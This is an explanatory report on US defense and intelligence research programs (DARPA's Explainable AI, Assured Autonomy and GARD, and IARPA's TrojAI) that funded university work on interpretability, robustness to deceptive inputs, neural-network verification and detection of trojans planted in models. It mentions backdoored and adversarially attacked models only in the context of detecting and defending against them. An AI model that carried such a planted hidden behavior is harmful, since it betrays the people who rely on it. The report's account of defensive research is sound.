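# Defense and Intelligence Research Programs as Early Funders of Academic Work on AI Interpretability, Robustness and Trojans

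## Two agencies, four programs, and how they pay universities

The people who build modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems often cannot explain a system's answers or guarantee its behavior. From 2017 on, two US government research agencies paid university teams to work on this weakness. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) works for the Department of Defense, and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) works for the intelligence agencies. Both wanted AI that soldiers and analysts could rely on. Several of the problems they chose also matter to AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, including the loss of human control over it.

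Both agencies funded this work through programs, which are research efforts with a stated goal and a fixed end date, run by one official and carried out by outside teams. DARPA's Explainable AI program paid teams to build systems that give users reasons for their outputs. Its Assured Autonomy program funded work on evidence that vehicles with learned components would stay safe. A third DARPA program, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), funded defenses against inputs that an attacker has altered to fool a system. IARPA's Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) program paid teams to search finished models for hidden behavior that someone had planted.

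### Networks, weights and training

All four programs dealt with machine learning, in which engineers do not write a system's rules but let a procedure find them from examples. The usual product is a neural network, a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. If the input is a photograph, the first list holds the brightness of each pixel. The numbers then pass through layers of simple units. A typical unit multiplies each number that reaches it by a stored number, adds up the products, and passes on the sum, or zero if the sum is negative:

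output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers. The w's and the constant b are the network's weights, and a large network has billions of them. The weights start out random. The training procedure runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and changes every weight a little in the direction that shrinks the error. After many repetitions, the network usually does well on new examples.

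A classifier is a network that scores each of a fixed set of labels ("truck", "bus", "tank") and outputs the label with the highest score. A language model similarly takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Software picks one, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. Today's chat assistants are language models that have been trained further.

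Someone who has a neural network's file can read every weight and still not know what rule the weights implement. Most of the agencies' concerns follow from this. An analyst gets a recommendation without a reason, and an engineer cannot check the network line by line, as one might check ordinary code. Attackers can search for inputs that make the network fail, and a buyer cannot tell by inspecting the weights whether the seller trained in a hidden behavior.

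The programs were designed when image classifiers were the standard case. OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, in February 2019, the same month that DARPA published its GARD call and IARPA first presented TrojAI to possible applicants. According to the program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), TrojAI could begin work on large language models only after February 2023, when Meta released its LLaMA models with weights that researchers could obtain.

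### The agencies and their program managers

The US government created DARPA after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. DARPA's *Structured for innovation* describes the agency's mission as a commitment never again to "face a strategic technical surprise". The agency has no laboratories of its own and pays companies, universities and institutes to do the research. Explainable AI, Assured Autonomy and GARD all came from the Information Innovation Office, one of its six technical offices. IARPA, which is under the Director of National Intelligence, funds outside research the same way.

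The program manager is the agency official who designs a program, picks its teams, and can cut or redirect them. According to DARPA's *Program Managers* page, these officials typically serve less than five years, which is hardly longer than a program lasts, so programs change managers. David Gunning designed Explainable AI and handed it to Matt Turek in 2019. Sandeep Neema launched Assured Autonomy, and William Martin was its lead by May 2022, according to *Assured Autonomy* (2022) from the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E.

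### GARD from call to final delivery

GARD is the easiest program to follow because DARPA set out nearly every step in advance. Hava Siegelmann was the program manager. On 6 February 2019 DARPA held a proposers' day, a meeting for possible applicants. Six days later it published a broad agency announcement, a public call for proposals that sets a program's goals, technical areas and milestones. *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019) gave applicants two weeks to send an optional five-page abstract and about two months to send a full proposal. The abstract had to explain what the team was trying to do, where current methods fell short, what was new, and which milestones the team would reach. DARPA excluded research that "primarily results in evolutionary improvements", along with any project aimed solely at defending against specific attacks.

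The call split the work into two packages, called technical areas, for different teams to bid on. DARPA expected to fund several teams to develop theory and defenses, and a single team to build the testbed, the shared software for running attacks against those defenses. An organization selected for one area could not do any work in the other, so no team would build the testbed used to evaluate its own defenses. A separate government evaluator, not recruited through the call, would devise the test scenarios and run the evaluations. The people who build a program's tests and score its researchers are called the test and evaluation team, and the researchers, whether at a university, a company or an institute, are called performers.

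DARPA judged proposals first on scientific merit, then on relevance to its mission, then on whether the costs were realistic. The winners worked to a 48-month schedule with phases of 12, 18 and 18 months. Evaluation meetings took place twice a year, with the main one near the end of each phase. Defenses for images had to score above 0.3 in the first phase, 0.7 in the second and 0.95 in the third, on a scale where 1 means that a defense restores all the accuracy an attack destroys. DARPA reserved the right to pay in increments, with later phases as options, which gives a manager a natural point at which to drop a team. Between evaluations, performers had to submit quarterly technical reports, monthly financial reports and their source code, and hold a monthly call with the manager.

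This is close supervision for a university, but the work is not secret. DARPA treated GARD as basic research, expected to place no restrictions on publication, and refused classified proposals. It excluded attacks on military systems, counted papers as deliverables, and expected the testbed team to release its software as open source.

IARPA took scoring further in TrojAI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement institute, was one of four test partners and ran a series of rounds. For each round, the testers assembled a collection of models, some clean and some with trojans, and withheld part of it. Performers submitted their detectors as self-contained software packages, which NIST ran on the hidden models without internet access, and the scores appeared on a public leaderboard. Reese and colleagues explain that the models were hidden because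 a team that had the test set could solve it by human inspection, and the program wanted detectors that work unattended. The rounds ran from image classifiers in June 2020 to language models in 2024. Outside teams could also enter, and NIST released reference datasets publicly. The organizers report that fewer outsiders took part than they had hoped, although researchers elsewhere did build on the datasets.

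DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016) called for each team to demonstrate its system on its own test problems for 18 months, and then for all teams to tackle common problems from a government evaluator for another 30. DARPA dropped the common test after deciding that it would learn more from a range of problems.

Programs last three to five years on average, after which the agency moves its resources to other priorities, according to DARPA's *Our Research*. Only what a program's performers and testers have published remains afterward, such as TrojAI's datasets or the Explainable AI toolkit that XAITK hosts.

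### Where universities come in

Some universities led teams and others joined them, so a list of lead contractors understates how many universities a program reached. The University of California, Berkeley led an Explainable AI team that included Boston University, the University of Amsterdam and the software company Kitware. Charles River Analytics, a company, led another, with researchers from the University of Massachusetts and Brown University. Gunning and Aha's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* listed eleven such teams in 2019, plus one for the psychology of explanation, with the Naval Research Laboratory as evaluator. IARPA's *TrojAI* page names Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International as that program's lead contractors, none of which is a university. But the performers who co-wrote TrojAI's final report include academics at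 Purdue, Indiana University Bloomington, the University of California, San Diego and Boston University.

The programs also differ in the legal form of payment. For GARD, DARPA was willing to use grants, procurement contracts or agreements in between. For Explainable AI, it ruled out grants and offered contracts, cooperative agreements (under which agency staff take a substantial part in the work) and a flexible instrument called an "other transaction". In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, his slides for the proposers' day, Gunning (2016) expected eight to twelve development teams at roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year each.

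Under an ordinary grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic academic research outside medicine, the professor rather than the agency picks the question. Other academics review the proposal for its intellectual merit and wider benefits, and the grantee then works for some years with little more than an annual report to write. The NSF does not run the resulting code against a hidden test, and a grantee whose idea fails can usually switch to a better one without asking for a new contract.

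Philanthropic grants vary more, because they follow the donor's aims. A foundation's staff may approach a group they already trust, without an open competition, and fund a laboratory's general work instead of specific deliverables. Much of the early funding for research labeled AI safety came this way, from donors such as Open Philanthropy.

These differences affect what gets studied. A DARPA manager can require work that an academic career does not reward. Gunning required each development team to combine a machine-learning group with a human-computer interaction group, a partnership few computer scientists would have sought on their own. The manager can also get comparable scores from rival teams. But the manager decides which problems the money can be spent on. DARPA limited GARD to attacks already in the literature and excluded questions of privacy and data theft, so researchers who wanted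 to invent new attacks or study those questions needed another funder.

### Timeline

| Program | Agency | Call for proposals | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | DARPA | 10 August 2016 | May 2017 | 2021 |
| Assured Autonomy | DARPA | August 2017 | 2018 (planned) | 2022 (planned) |
| GARD | DARPA | 12 February 2019 | DARPA named teams in 2020 | after four years (planned) |
| TrojAI | IARPA | 2 May 2019 | 2020 | final report 23 January 2026 |

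Explainable AI had the longest lead time. DARPA formulated it in 2015, two years before any team started work, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021).

The dates of Assured Autonomy are less certain than those of the other programs. DARPA (2017) announced the program on 16 August 2017. The day before, Neema (2017) had laid out phases of 18, 15 and 15 months, from spring 2018 to spring 2022, in *Assured Autonomy*, his briefing for applicants. DARPA (2020) reported in January 2020 that the first phase had recently ended, which fits his plan. DOT&E still listed the program as current in May 2022, just after the planned finish, but an entry in a project list is weak evidence that work was continuing.

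TrojAI began with a proposers' day on 26 February 2019. IARPA extended the program in 2022, adding more kinds of models and the new task of removing a trojan without damaging the model.

### "Safety-adjacent" work

These programs are safety-adjacent, meaning that they study problems AI safety researchers also care about, but neither agency designed them to prevent an AI catastrophe. For example, DARPA funded research on explanation with an intelligence analyst in mind, who must decide whether to act on a computer's recommendation. A safety researcher may want to look inside the same kind of network to find out whether it is pursuing an aim that its makers never intended. Both want to know why the system did what it did, but an explanation that satisfies the analyst could be useless to the researcher.

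How much the programs mattered to AI safety therefore depends on more than the overlap in subject. It depends partly on how much of the research would not have happened without the money, since professors already working on these problems might have written much the same papers with other funding. It also depends on how far the defense purpose differed from worry about catastrophe, since a method for detecting a foreign saboteur's work may fail on a system that went wrong in training without any sabotage. Finally, it depends on whether AI safety researchers adopted the programs' methods, datasets and ways of testing, or little beyond a shared vocabulary.

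## Explanation: DARPA's Explainable AI program

DARPA aimed Explainable AI, the oldest of the four programs, at people who use AI systems but did not build them. In its 2016 call, DARPA described this end user as someone who depends on a system's decisions, recommendations or actions and so needs to understand the reasons for them. Examples included an intelligence analyst who must weed out false alarms among a system's recommendations, and a test operator of a new autonomous system who has to work out how to use it on later missions. Gunning and Aha later gave the example of an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle along a route.

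In this program, an explanation is an account of a system's output that helps a user understand the system, trust it to the right degree and manage it. The call for proposals set four goals, roughly in order of difficulty. Users should be able to learn why the system made a particular decision, see its general strengths and weaknesses, predict its behavior, and perhaps correct its mistakes. DARPA considered the last goal out of reach for most machine learning of the time, and its briefing slides for applicants listed it as "extra credit".

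An explanation therefore succeeds if a person does better with it than without it. Two related ideas are judged by different standards. An interpretable model, such as a short list of rules, is simple enough for a person to read directly, so it needs no separate explanation. Mechanistic interpretability, which AI safety researchers later took up, is the attempt to work out a network's computations from its weights and activations (the numbers its units output for a given input). An analyst might find "this is a truck because it has a cargo bed" clear and useful even if the network had relied on the road under the truck. A correct account of the weights might run to hundreds of pages that no analyst has time to read.

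### Saliency maps

In its call, DARPA suggested three ways to explain an AI system's answers. Deep explanation modifies a neural network, or adds a second one, so that the answers come with reasons. The interpretable-models approach replaces the network with a model that people can understand. Model induction leaves the original system unchanged, tests it as a black box (a system whose workings the user cannot follow), and builds a simpler model that approximates it. DARPA funded all three to give later developers a range of options, from very accurate systems with some explanation to less accurate ones that are easy to understand.

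In a November 2017 update, DARPA listed six of the eleven development teams under deep explanation. Several teams used saliency maps, heat maps laid over an image to mark the pixels that most affected the output. A simple way to make one is to cover a small patch of the image with gray, run the classifier again, and record how far the score for a label such as "truck" falls. After repeating this for every patch, the software colors the patches that mattered most. Other methods use the weights to calculate how much a slight change to each pixel would change the score.

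A saliency map shows which pixels are important but not how the network used them. The Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin illustrated this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) with a photograph of a dog. The map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Researchers often display only the map for the correct label, which can make both the map and the classifier look better than they are.

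### Network dissection

A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed a method for finding out what the units inside a network respond to. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) presented the method in April 2017, a month before the program's teams started work, and acknowledged other funders. MIT then took part in Explainable AI on a team led by the research company Raytheon BBN. An extended version of the paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), acknowledged the program's funding. DARPA therefore funded the further development of an existing method.

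In an image classifier, many units work as sliding filters. Each one scans the picture and produces a grid of numbers, with high values wherever its pattern occurs. Network dissection matches these units to concepts that people can name:

1. The researchers assemble images in which every concept is already marked, mostly pixel by pixel. Their collection covered 1,197 concepts, including colors, textures, objects and scenes.
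2. They run all the images through the network and record the unit's output at every position.
3. They set a threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. The pixels above it, once the grid has been enlarged to the size of the image, form the unit's mask.
4. For each concept, they compare the mask with the marked pixels by computing the intersection over union (IoU), summed over the images that carry labels of the same kind:

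IoU = pixels in both the mask and the concept ÷ pixels in either one

5. They label the unit with the concept that scores highest, and call it a detector for that concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

Suppose a unit's mask covers 600 pixels across the collection, 1,000 pixels are marked as "lamp", and 200 pixels belong to both. The union is 600 + 1,000 − 200 = 1,400 pixels, so the IoU is 200 ÷ 1,400, or about 0.14. If 5,000 pixels are marked as "window" and the mask shares 100 of them, the IoU is 100 ÷ 5,500, or about 0.02. The unit gets the label "lamp" because its IoU with "lamp" is higher.

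The threshold of 0.04 is low. If a unit's mask and the lamps in the images each cover 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 77 pixels is enough to call the unit a "lamp detector", though it misses more than nine-tenths of the lamp pixels. Bau and colleagues found that changing the threshold changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. A unit with poor overlap can still be useful. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), a later study that the program helped fund, examined a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. One unit matched airplanes with an IoU of just 0.09, but a simple cutoff on its strongest response distinguished airplanes from other objects in a separate image collection with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%, even though nobody had labeled airplanes in the network's training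 data.

In the 2017 study, paid online raters judged whether each label described the image patches that most strongly activated its unit. In the last filter layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. These percentages leave out units that the raters could not interpret, about a quarter of the last layer. The method also cannot name a concept that is missing from the image collection, and it sometimes picks an odd label, such as "crosswalk" for a unit that a person had labeled "horizontal lines".

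A match between a unit and a concept is only a correlation, so the 2020 study tested whether the network used the units. The researchers deleted units by forcing their output to zero. For the "ski resort" scene, the four units whose removal reduced accuracy the most detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without those four, out of 512 in the layer, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Without the 20 most important units it fell to 53.5%, close to guessing, while accuracy over all 365 scenes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When the researchers kept only those 20 units, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%.

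This is good evidence about the inside of a network, which a saliency map cannot provide. But it is not yet an explanation in DARPA's sense, because an analyst cannot use a list of units. Raytheon BBN planned to translate the active units into sentences, so that the system could report that an object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars.

### Readable models and experiments on black boxes

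The call cited Bayesian rule lists, which Rudin had helped to develop, for the interpretable-models route. To predict strokes, the procedure first gathers conditions that many patient records meet, such as a particular age range combined with a particular illness. It arranges a few of these in an ordered list ("if A, the risk is X; otherwise, if B, the risk is Y; …") and estimates the risk for each rule from the matching patients. It then scores the list on how well it fits the data and how short it is, and searches for a better one by adding, dropping and reordering rules. A doctor can read the finished list in a minute and see which rule applied to a patient.

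Among the program's teams, the University of Texas at Dallas followed this route most closely. It worked on probabilistic models whose structure lets a computer calculate answers efficiently, a family that includes decision trees. The team tested them on recognizing activities in cooking videos, with an interface that let users correct the model or add background knowledge.

Charles River Analytics used model induction. One of its test cases was a network that detects pedestrians in photographs. According to Gunning and Aha, the team's software first probes the network's internal representation for concepts that a person would recognize. It then runs experiments, systematically including or removing those concepts and recording the effect on the output. From the results it builds a causal model of how strongly each concept influences the answer, and turns this model into a short narrative.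 A user can then ask how the answer would have changed if some feature of the image had been different.

Rutgers University's method, Bayesian teaching, explains a model by searching the training data for the few examples that would best lead a person to the model's own conclusion. If a classifier judges a face angry, the user sees some similar faces that it also judges angry and some dissimilar ones that it does not. Gunning and Aha reported that such examples made people's reasoning about a model more accurate for unfamiliar images and helped them judge when to trust it on familiar ones.

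### How the program tested explanations

Five teams worked only on data analysis, such as answering questions about images and video. Three worked only on autonomy, such as simulated drones and game-playing agents, and three worked on both. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. In its account, an explanation shapes the user's mental model (their idea of how the system works), which leads to better performance on the task and then to appropriate trust. The Naval Research Laboratory, the program's evaluator, based its measures on this sequence. Teams were to assess the quality of the explanation, the user's satisfaction, the accuracy of the mental model, the user's success at the task, and whether the user knew when to rely on the system.

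For the first evaluation, in fall 2018, the laboratory asked for experiments with four conditions. Users worked either with the new system, which gave full, partial or no explanations, or with a standard system that could not produce explanations. The partial condition could show which part of an explanation was responsible for any effect. Two more evaluations followed in the program's second phase.

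In their 2021 retrospective, Gunning and colleagues reported about 12,700 participants. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiment, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 worked alone, for example through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Most of the evidence therefore comes from unsupervised participants, and how well it applies to trained analysts and operators is an open question.

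After DARPA dropped the common test problems, each team kept its own task, users and measures. For the final year, a group led by Eric Vorm of the Naval Research Laboratory wrote a system for scoring the experiments on their choice of task, users, hypothesis, data collection and analysis. This raised the standard of the studies. But the scores rated only how sound each experiment was, so they could not be used to compare the quality of different teams' explanations, and the program never ranked the methods.

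### What the user studies found

Oregon State University published a series of linked studies with mixed results. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reported the first, which had 124 participants without AI training. They watched an agent that had learned a simple strategy game by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. At each of 14 decisions, the agent chose which of four areas to attack. One group of participants saw no explanations, a second saw saliency maps, a third saw bars breaking down the rewards the agent expected from each choice, and a fourth saw both maps and bars.

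Participants predicted each move before seeing it, and at the end they described in writing how the agent worked. Only the group that received both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions than the group that received none. Predictions were erratic in every group, and the researchers found no evidence that any group improved over the session.

The team suspected that the agent itself was part of the problem, since it had no explicit model of its game that a person could understand. *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, describes how they then built an agent that plans by searching a tree of possible future moves, and showed the tree to users. In a comparison with 22 students, the 11 who saw the tree made 48 remarks about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanation, while the 11 who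 saw an agent without look-ahead made 20. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because the groups were small and a count of remarks is a soft measure.

In the last study, both groups saw the same explanations and were asked to find flaws in the agent's reasoning. One group also followed a procedure based on the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s to help units learn from exercises. This group wrote down what they thought the agent should do, watched what it did, explained why, and noted what they would change. They filed 13.2 problem reports on average, against 6.3 for the other group. They also found a larger share of the ten real flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct. This is the strongest result in the series, and the procedure accounts for it because the explanations did not differ. Dodge and colleagues concluded that making use of an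 explanation is a kind of learning that takes effort.

Visual question answering, in which a system answers a typed question about a picture, was one of the program's main test problems. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018) found that people could predict a system's answers and failures better than chance, and that they improved with practice, but that existing kinds of explanation did not improve their predictions. Gunning and Aha, by contrast, reported that explanations from SRI International's team substantially improved users' performance on a visual question answering task, but they gave no figures. Both findings can be true, since a person might get more help from a system without getting better at predicting its mistakes. Predicting mistakes is the more valuable skill, though, for an operator deciding when to rely on a machine.

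Gunning and colleagues also highlighted a Berkeley result that users trusted a system more if it could take their advice as well as explain itself. But DARPA's stated aim was appropriate trust, so an increase in trust meets that aim only if the system deserves it.

### The dispute over accuracy

DARPA built the program on the premise that accuracy and explainability conflict. Its announcement described an "inherent tension" between them and said that the most accurate methods, such as deep learning, were often the least explainable. A chart in the announcement showed neural networks as accurate but opaque and decision trees as explainable but less accurate.

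Rudin reprinted the chart as an example of a myth, pointing out that it plots no data and that its axes have no units. DARPA's own slides marked the explainability axis "notional", but the premise still shaped what the agency funded. Rudin argued that when the data consist of meaningful columns, such as age or income, simple and complex methods usually do about equally well after careful preparation. She cited COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs but is no more accurate than a three-rule model based on age and the number of past crimes. In her work predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the methods differed by at most 1%. Models that the team could read also exposed errors in the data, and fixing these improved the predictions.

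She also objected to explaining black boxes at all. If a simple model reproduced the original perfectly, nobody would need the original. A simple model that agrees with the original 90% of the time gives a misleading account in the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are. Even when the two models agree, they may use different information. An "explanation" might attribute a risk score to race when the original system used only age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race.

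This objection is hard to answer for model induction. It has less force against network dissection, which studies the network itself instead of a substitute. For example, network dissection can show that the network can no longer recognize ski resorts without certain units, though such a finding is incomplete.

The MIT experiments also bear on the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The two can evidently rise together, move in opposite directions, or vary independently. Bau and colleagues randomly mixed together the 256 units in AlexNet's last filter layer, in a way that the next layer could exactly undo. The network's answers stayed the same, but the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. In another test, a common training technique called batch normalization raised accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but made the units much harder to interpret. Making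 the layer three times as wide, along with some changes to the layers after it, lowered accuracy by half a percentage point and produced many more concept detectors. Across networks, those with more object detectors tended to do better when reused for a new task.

By 2021 the managers had changed their view of the tension between performance and explainability. Gunning and colleagues called it an assumption that had fitted the research of its time, and reported evidence that explanation can improve performance, though they added that this might not hold in every case. The likely reason for the improvement is that a system trained to give reasons as well as answers gets more feedback from each example, which can push it toward relevant features. *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (2024) likewise describes work in which learning from human-written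 explanations may help a model answer more accurately.

This does not answer Rudin, because a model can give better answers and still produce reasons that do not describe how it reached them. On the original premise, her argument is stronger than DARPA's for data in tables. For images, video and game-playing agents, which made up most of DARPA's test problems, the premise was a reasonable working guess. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, though she thinks designers can build some interpretability into such systems without losing accuracy.

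### What failed, and later judgments

The program's clearest failure was the computational model of explanation. DARPA wanted the psychology team to turn theories of explanation into software that could predict how well a given explanation would work, and to deliver it after 24 months. Developers could then have checked explanations without recruiting people each time. Gunning and colleagues wrote that the model "proved to be a bridge too far". The team instead produced descriptive models, which guided the design of the user studies. The managers also concluded that no single kind of explanation suits everyone, that measuring the effect of explanations needed much more work, and that researchers often had to be pushed to cooperate across disciplines.

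The program's software also fell short of the original ambition. The call had described an open "plug-and-play" architecture in which users could swap components from different teams. As the managers described it in 2021, the XAI Toolkit is instead a public website that collects the teams' code, papers and reports as separate items. It is meant for anyone who has to check an AI system before relying on it, and developers can use individual items. Another of the program's products, an interactive tool for examining training data that someone has tampered with, was used on IARPA's TrojAI datasets.

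Later work has criticized the idea of explaining black boxes to end users. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats Rudin's proposal that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives without first proving that no interpretable model is about as accurate. It also cites a survey of organizations that use explanation methods, which found that engineers often use the explanations internally for troubleshooting and never show them to users. DARPA, by contrast, had intended explanations mainly for end users. The survey does suggest that the methods are useful for debugging by people who already understand the system.

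Members of the psychology team continued to study how to test explanations. The publications listed in Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* include recommendations from 2021 and 2022 for assessing AI systems together with the people who use them, and a 2023 paper on the minimum rigor such tests need.

Research on individual units has grown a great deal since the program ended, and much of it faces the problem of telling whether a label fits, which network dissection first tried to solve with IoU. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines units to include single neurons, directions that combine many neurons, and the features extracted by sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that try to separate a layer's activity into readable parts. The paper proposes sanity checks for the scores that researchers use to grade labels, and reports that many common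 scores fail them, barely changing even when the concept labels change drastically. These checks test whether a label is true of the network and don't involve end users.

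## Assurance: DARPA's Assured Autonomy program

The explanations in DARPA's first program were for a person who could weigh a system's recommendation and reject it. An aircraft that steers itself may have nobody on board to do that, so engineers have to decide before it moves whether it is safe enough. For that they need assurance, which is evidence, assembled into an argument, that a system will behave acceptably in stated conditions. When Neema briefed applicants to the Assured Autonomy program in 2017, he called assurance "a positive declaration intended to give confidence".

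Testing supplies some of the evidence, but it shows only how a system behaved during the tests, and finding rare failures takes an enormous number of trials. Neema cited a 2016 estimate by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that establishing a self-driving car's safety by driving it would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion.

A benchmark score is even weaker evidence, because it averages over examples that someone happened to collect. Suppose a network reads ten camera images a second and is right 99.9% of the time. In ten minutes of taxiing, it will misread about six of 6,000 images. The score would be the same whether those mistakes were scattered or consecutive. Scattered mistakes may do no harm, since the next image corrects each one, but six in a row near the edge of the runway could put the aircraft on the grass.

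### Why learning breaks certification

According to Collins Aerospace, an avionics company that led one of the program's teams, civil certification assumes that a manufacturer completely specifies a component's correct behavior and verifies it before the aircraft operates. Military buyers refer to the same processes. According to Neema's briefing, engineers can provide this kind of assurance for electronic brakes that a driver operates by hand, but not for the same brakes when a neural network decides from camera images that a collision is coming.

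A neural network that detects pedestrians has no written specification, because nobody can define a pedestrian in pixel values, so engineers supply labeled pictures instead. "Data is the specification!", Neema wrote in his slides for *Should You Rely on That AI?* (2021), a panel at ARLIS, the University of Maryland's security research laboratory. He added that the usual measures of test coverage become meaningless. For ordinary software, engineers count how many of the program's branches their tests exercise. A network does the same arithmetic on every image, so a few images exercise all of its code but reveal little about how it will handle others. The units that output zero differ from image to image, and a network of 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of zero and nonzero units, a number with 91 digits.

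Neema pointed out that existing safety standards also assume that a system does not learn or change after deployment. The program addressed this with "continual assurance", in which engineers provide a provisional assurance when they design the system and software keeps checking it while the system runs. Neema called the resulting evidence conditional because it is valid only while the conditions the engineers assumed still hold.

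### Teams, vehicles and targets

DARPA stopped taking proposals in October 2017, two months after it published the call. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, records 34 bids. HRL Laboratories, a company, won a contract in May 2018 worth up to $12.6 million. The contract's term was six years and four months, longer than the four years Neema had planned for the whole program.

Neema's 2021 slides list Vanderbilt University, the University of Pennsylvania, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley among the performers. SAIL (2018), a research group at Imperial, had announced its award. Stanford University and the University of Minnesota worked on the Collins team, and Carnegie Mellon University worked with HRL.

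The teams tried their tools on three kinds of vehicle. Inside Defense reported that Boeing provided simulators and a modified Cessna. Northrop Grumman provided an autonomous undersea vehicle, and an Army research center worked with HRL on the Polaris MRZR, a military off-road vehicle.

Neema offered numerical targets as illustrations and asked applicants to propose their own. Design tools were to handle systems with 20 state variables in the first phase, and systems with 100 state variables and four to six learned components in the third. Monitoring software was to add 50% to a system's normal computing load at first and 10% by the end. The number of physical trials, which was 10,000 to 100,000 at the time, was to fall by a factor of 1,000. DARPA's account of the first phase, *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), describes demonstrations but does not give results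 against these targets.

### Proving a property for every input in a set

A neural-network verifier is a program that takes a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of bad outputs, and tries to establish that f(x) is outside Y for every x in X. The set X usually contains infinitely many inputs, so the verifier calculates with ranges of numbers. A network with two units is enough to show the method:

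h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose x ranges from −1 to 1, and the engineers want proof that y never exceeds 1.5. The verifier first bounds each unit separately and finds that h₁ and h₂ both lie between 0 and 1. Adding these bounds puts y between 0 and 2, which is too wide a range to prove the limit. The range is too wide because bounding the units separately doesn't account for the fact that one of them is always zero.

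The verifier therefore splits the inputs into two halves. For x from −1 to 0, h₁ is zero, so y lies between 0 and 1. The same holds for the other half, with the units swapped. Since y stays below 1.5 in both halves, the property is proved for every x. If the limit were 0.5, the proof would fail, and a search would find a counterexample such as x = 1, where y = 1.

A verifier can also run out of time without an answer. Each split doubles the number of cases, and a large network may need splits on thousands of units. Most of the research goes into tighter bounds, which reduce the number of splits needed.

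### A network that steers an aircraft

Taxiing was the program's test problem for aircraft, and Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, worked through a version of it at Stanford with money from NASA and the National Science Foundation. Their network takes a grayscale image of 8 × 16 pixels from a camera on the wing of a Cessna taxiing at 5 meters per second. It estimates p, the aircraft's distance from the centerline in meters, and θ, the angle in degrees between its heading and the runway. A fixed formula turns the estimates into a steering angle:

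steering angle = −0.74p − 0.44θ

If the aircraft is 5 meters to one side of the centerline and pointing straight ahead, the formula gives −3.7 degrees, which turns it back toward the centerline. Katz and colleagues wanted to prove that the aircraft would never leave the runway, whose edges are 10 meters from the centerline, and that it would move toward the centerline.

The set of inputs was the hard part, because nobody can list the combinations of 128 pixel values that look like a runway. The researchers trained a second network, a generator, to draw such images from four numbers: p, θ and two more that stand for other variation, such as where the painted dashes fall. Its training data were 10,000 images from a flight simulator. They then joined the generator to the taxiing network, which gave them one network with four inputs. The proof proceeds as follows:

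1. The researchers divide all positions within 11 meters of the centerline and all headings within 30 degrees into 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimeters by half a degree.
2. For each cell, the verifier returns the smallest and largest steering angles that the network could command for any image the generator can draw there.
3. From those two angles and the aircraft's equations of motion, a program works out every cell the aircraft could occupy one time step later.
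4. The program marks the cells beyond the runway's edge as failures, then works backward and marks every cell from which the aircraft might reach a marked one.

An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell is certain to stay on the runway, given the generator's images. The unmarked cells included every starting position on the runway, as long as the heading error was reasonably small. The marked cells on the runway were near an edge, with the aircraft pointing outward. The result for these cells is inconclusive because the bounds are cautious and some of the aircraft might recover. A similar calculation, run forward, showed that every aircraft starting on the runway with a heading error under 10 degrees reaches a small region near the center within 16 seconds and stays there.

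The guarantee is only as good as the generator. Katz and colleagues measured the distance between each training image and the closest image the generator could produce. In the worst case, the angle of the runway's edge line was slightly off. That is reassuring about the training images, but they all came from one 200-meter stretch of a simulated runway. The researchers left other weather and times of day to later work.

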